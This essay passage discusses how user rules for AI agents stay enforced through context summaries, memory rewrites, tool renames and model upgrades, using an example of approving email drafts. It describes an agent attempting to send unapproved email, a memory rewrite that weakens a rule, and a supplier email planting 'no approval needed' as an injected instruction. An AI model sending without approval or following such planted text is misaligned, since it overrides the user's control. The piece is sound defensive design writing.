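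Claude Code warns at startup if a deny or ask rule names a tool that doesn't exist. The warning is meant to catch typos, and it doesn't cover tools that Anthropic has removed or names that contain an underscore. Tools from connected services have names that begin with "mcp__", so it doesn't cover them either. If a mail service renamed its sending tool, a user's rule could stop matching without this warning.

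People also overlook notices, so the safer response to an unmatched rule is to hold every action it might cover until the user answers.

### The email rule over eight months

In April, Ines asks the agent to arrange a conference with 60 suppliers. The conversation fills the context window three times. The first summary drops her rule, and the software adds it back from the record. At the fortieth supplier, the model tries to send an email without showing her a draft, and the check holds it. Ines corrects a price and approves the message. The software stores a checksum of the approved text, much as Debian's installer does with configuration files, so the agent can't show her one text and send another. If the model changes a word after she approves, the check holds the email again.

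In June, the agent rewrites its long-term memory and shortens the rule to "Prefers to review emails, likes quick replies". The check uses the record instead of the note, so the email still waits.

Later, Ines writes, "Just send the lunch confirmations yourself." The software proposes an exception and adds it to the record after she confirms. It must accept such changes only from Ines. Otherwise a supplier could write "no approval needed" in an email, and the agent might treat that as her instruction.

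In October, the provider introduces a new model and renames the email tool. In 50 trial tasks, the old model presented a draft before sending 49 times and the new one 44 times. The check would hold the new model's other six emails, so Ines is still protected, although she'll see more messages that the model tried to send without her approval. Renaming the tool is riskier, because a check tied to the old name would let every email through. When the software detects that the rule no longer matches any tool, it holds all outgoing email and prompts Ines to confirm that the rule applies to the renamed tool. An urgent reply may be hours late if she is asleep.

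### Preferences that code can't check

Many preferences combine a fact that code can check, such as whether Ines pressed a button, with a judgement that it can't make, such as whether a message is kind.

| Preference | What code can check | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| "Show me the draft before you send any email" | Whether she approved this exact text | Nothing, once the scope is clear |
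| "Never use em dashes" | Whether the text contains one | Whether the rewritten sentence reads well |
| "Go gently when you write to my sister" | Whether the recipient is her sister | Whether the message is gentle |
| "Don't be pushy with suppliers" | How many reminders a supplier has received, and how far apart | Whether a single reminder sounds pushy |
| "Only interrupt me if it's important" | Whether the sender is on a list | Whether a message from a stranger is important |

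A countable rule can fail to capture the judgement it replaces. An agent limited to one reminder a week could still write a rude one, and the limit would block a friendly second reminder about a payment due tomorrow, which might be welcome. Code is more useful for deciding when a person should review something. For example, it can hold every email to Ines's sister so that Ines can judge the tone.

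A second model could review the drafts that Ines doesn't have time to read, comparing them with examples she considers pushy. The code editor VS Code has a similar check for risk. Under its "Assisted permissions" setting, a language model evaluates each tool call and prompts the user about any it doesn't approve, according to Microsoft's *AI settings reference*. The reviewing model will make mistakes, and the provider will eventually replace it too, so it needs its own tests. The settings page should distinguish the rules that the software enforces from those that a model may fail to follow.

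### Objections to durable overrides

A new attack can justify overriding a user's earlier choice, such as a choice to keep using outdated encryption. Most opt-outs given to agents conflict less with security fixes, because both usually restrict what the agent can do. When a fix does require overriding a user's choice, the provider can use a structured record of that choice to restore it once the danger has passed.

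**Changed wishes.** Ines may no longer want a rule she made years ago, or may have forgotten it. An expiry date would remove such rules, but it would also remove rules that people still rely on. Frequent reminders would bring back the repeated asking that newer laws try to limit. The software can instead mention the rule when it takes effect. When the check holds an email, the approval screen can add "You asked for this in March 2026" and a link to change the rule. Ines gets no extra prompt, and the rule stays unless she changes it.

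**Vague scope.** It may be unclear what a blanket refusal of AI covers. Waterfox, a browser based on Firefox, doesn't include language models, but in *Where Waterfox stands on AI and LLMs*, Kontos (2026) complains that some users now expect it to reject AI in every form. He argues that the field is decades old and that many of its technologies are inescapable. Mozilla is inconsistent in how it classifies Firefox's translations. Its help page describes them as generative AI, while Enzor-DeMeo uses them as an example of machine learning that people value.

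A company can avoid much of this dispute by publishing a list of what its switch covers. Mozilla does this, and users who disagree about translations can change that one setting. New features are harder to handle because the user could not have considered them. Blocking them until the user decides is the better default, since someone who has refused all the existing features can easily turn on a new one later.

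People who have to approve every action may stop reading the prompts. *How to Configure Claude Code Permissions* cites a figure from Anthropic that developers approve 93% of the agent's permission prompts. Most of those actions may have been fine, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness, but anyone who approves that often will find it hard to stay attentive. A lecture at UT Austin recommends deciding once what an agent can touch and when it must ask, instead of clicking through prompts.

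Ines could require approval only for actions that are hard to undo, such as sending, deleting and paying, and review routine replies together at the end of the day. Anthropic says its browser agent lets users allow one action or always allow actions on a site. An option in between, such as permission for the current task, would also help, and many people would want it. Claude Code has such an option for file changes, where approval lasts until the session ends.

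**Cost to the provider.** Testing every user's rules would be expensive. If a million users had ten rules each, running 300 tests per rule would take three billion tests for each new model. If the provider grouped similar rules into 500 common types, testing each type 300 times would take only 150,000 runs, and a few more could check each user's own wording. Code already protects rules like the one about drafts, so the provider could spend most of its tests on preferences that only the model can follow. Storing the rules adds little, since each takes up a few dozen tokens.

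Providers and employers set some limits that users can't override. In Claude Code, for instance, a rule can't remove a tool named EndConversation while any other tool remains. On business plans, an organisation's owners can let Claude search email but block it from sending any, and Anthropic states that individual users can't override this. Such limits are compatible with lasting overrides as long as users know about them. If Ines asks for something the provider won't honour, the software should refuse immediately instead of saving a rule that has no effect. If her employer requires approval only for emails to customers and she wants it for all emails, the software can apply her stricter rule, because it doesn't weaken her employer's.
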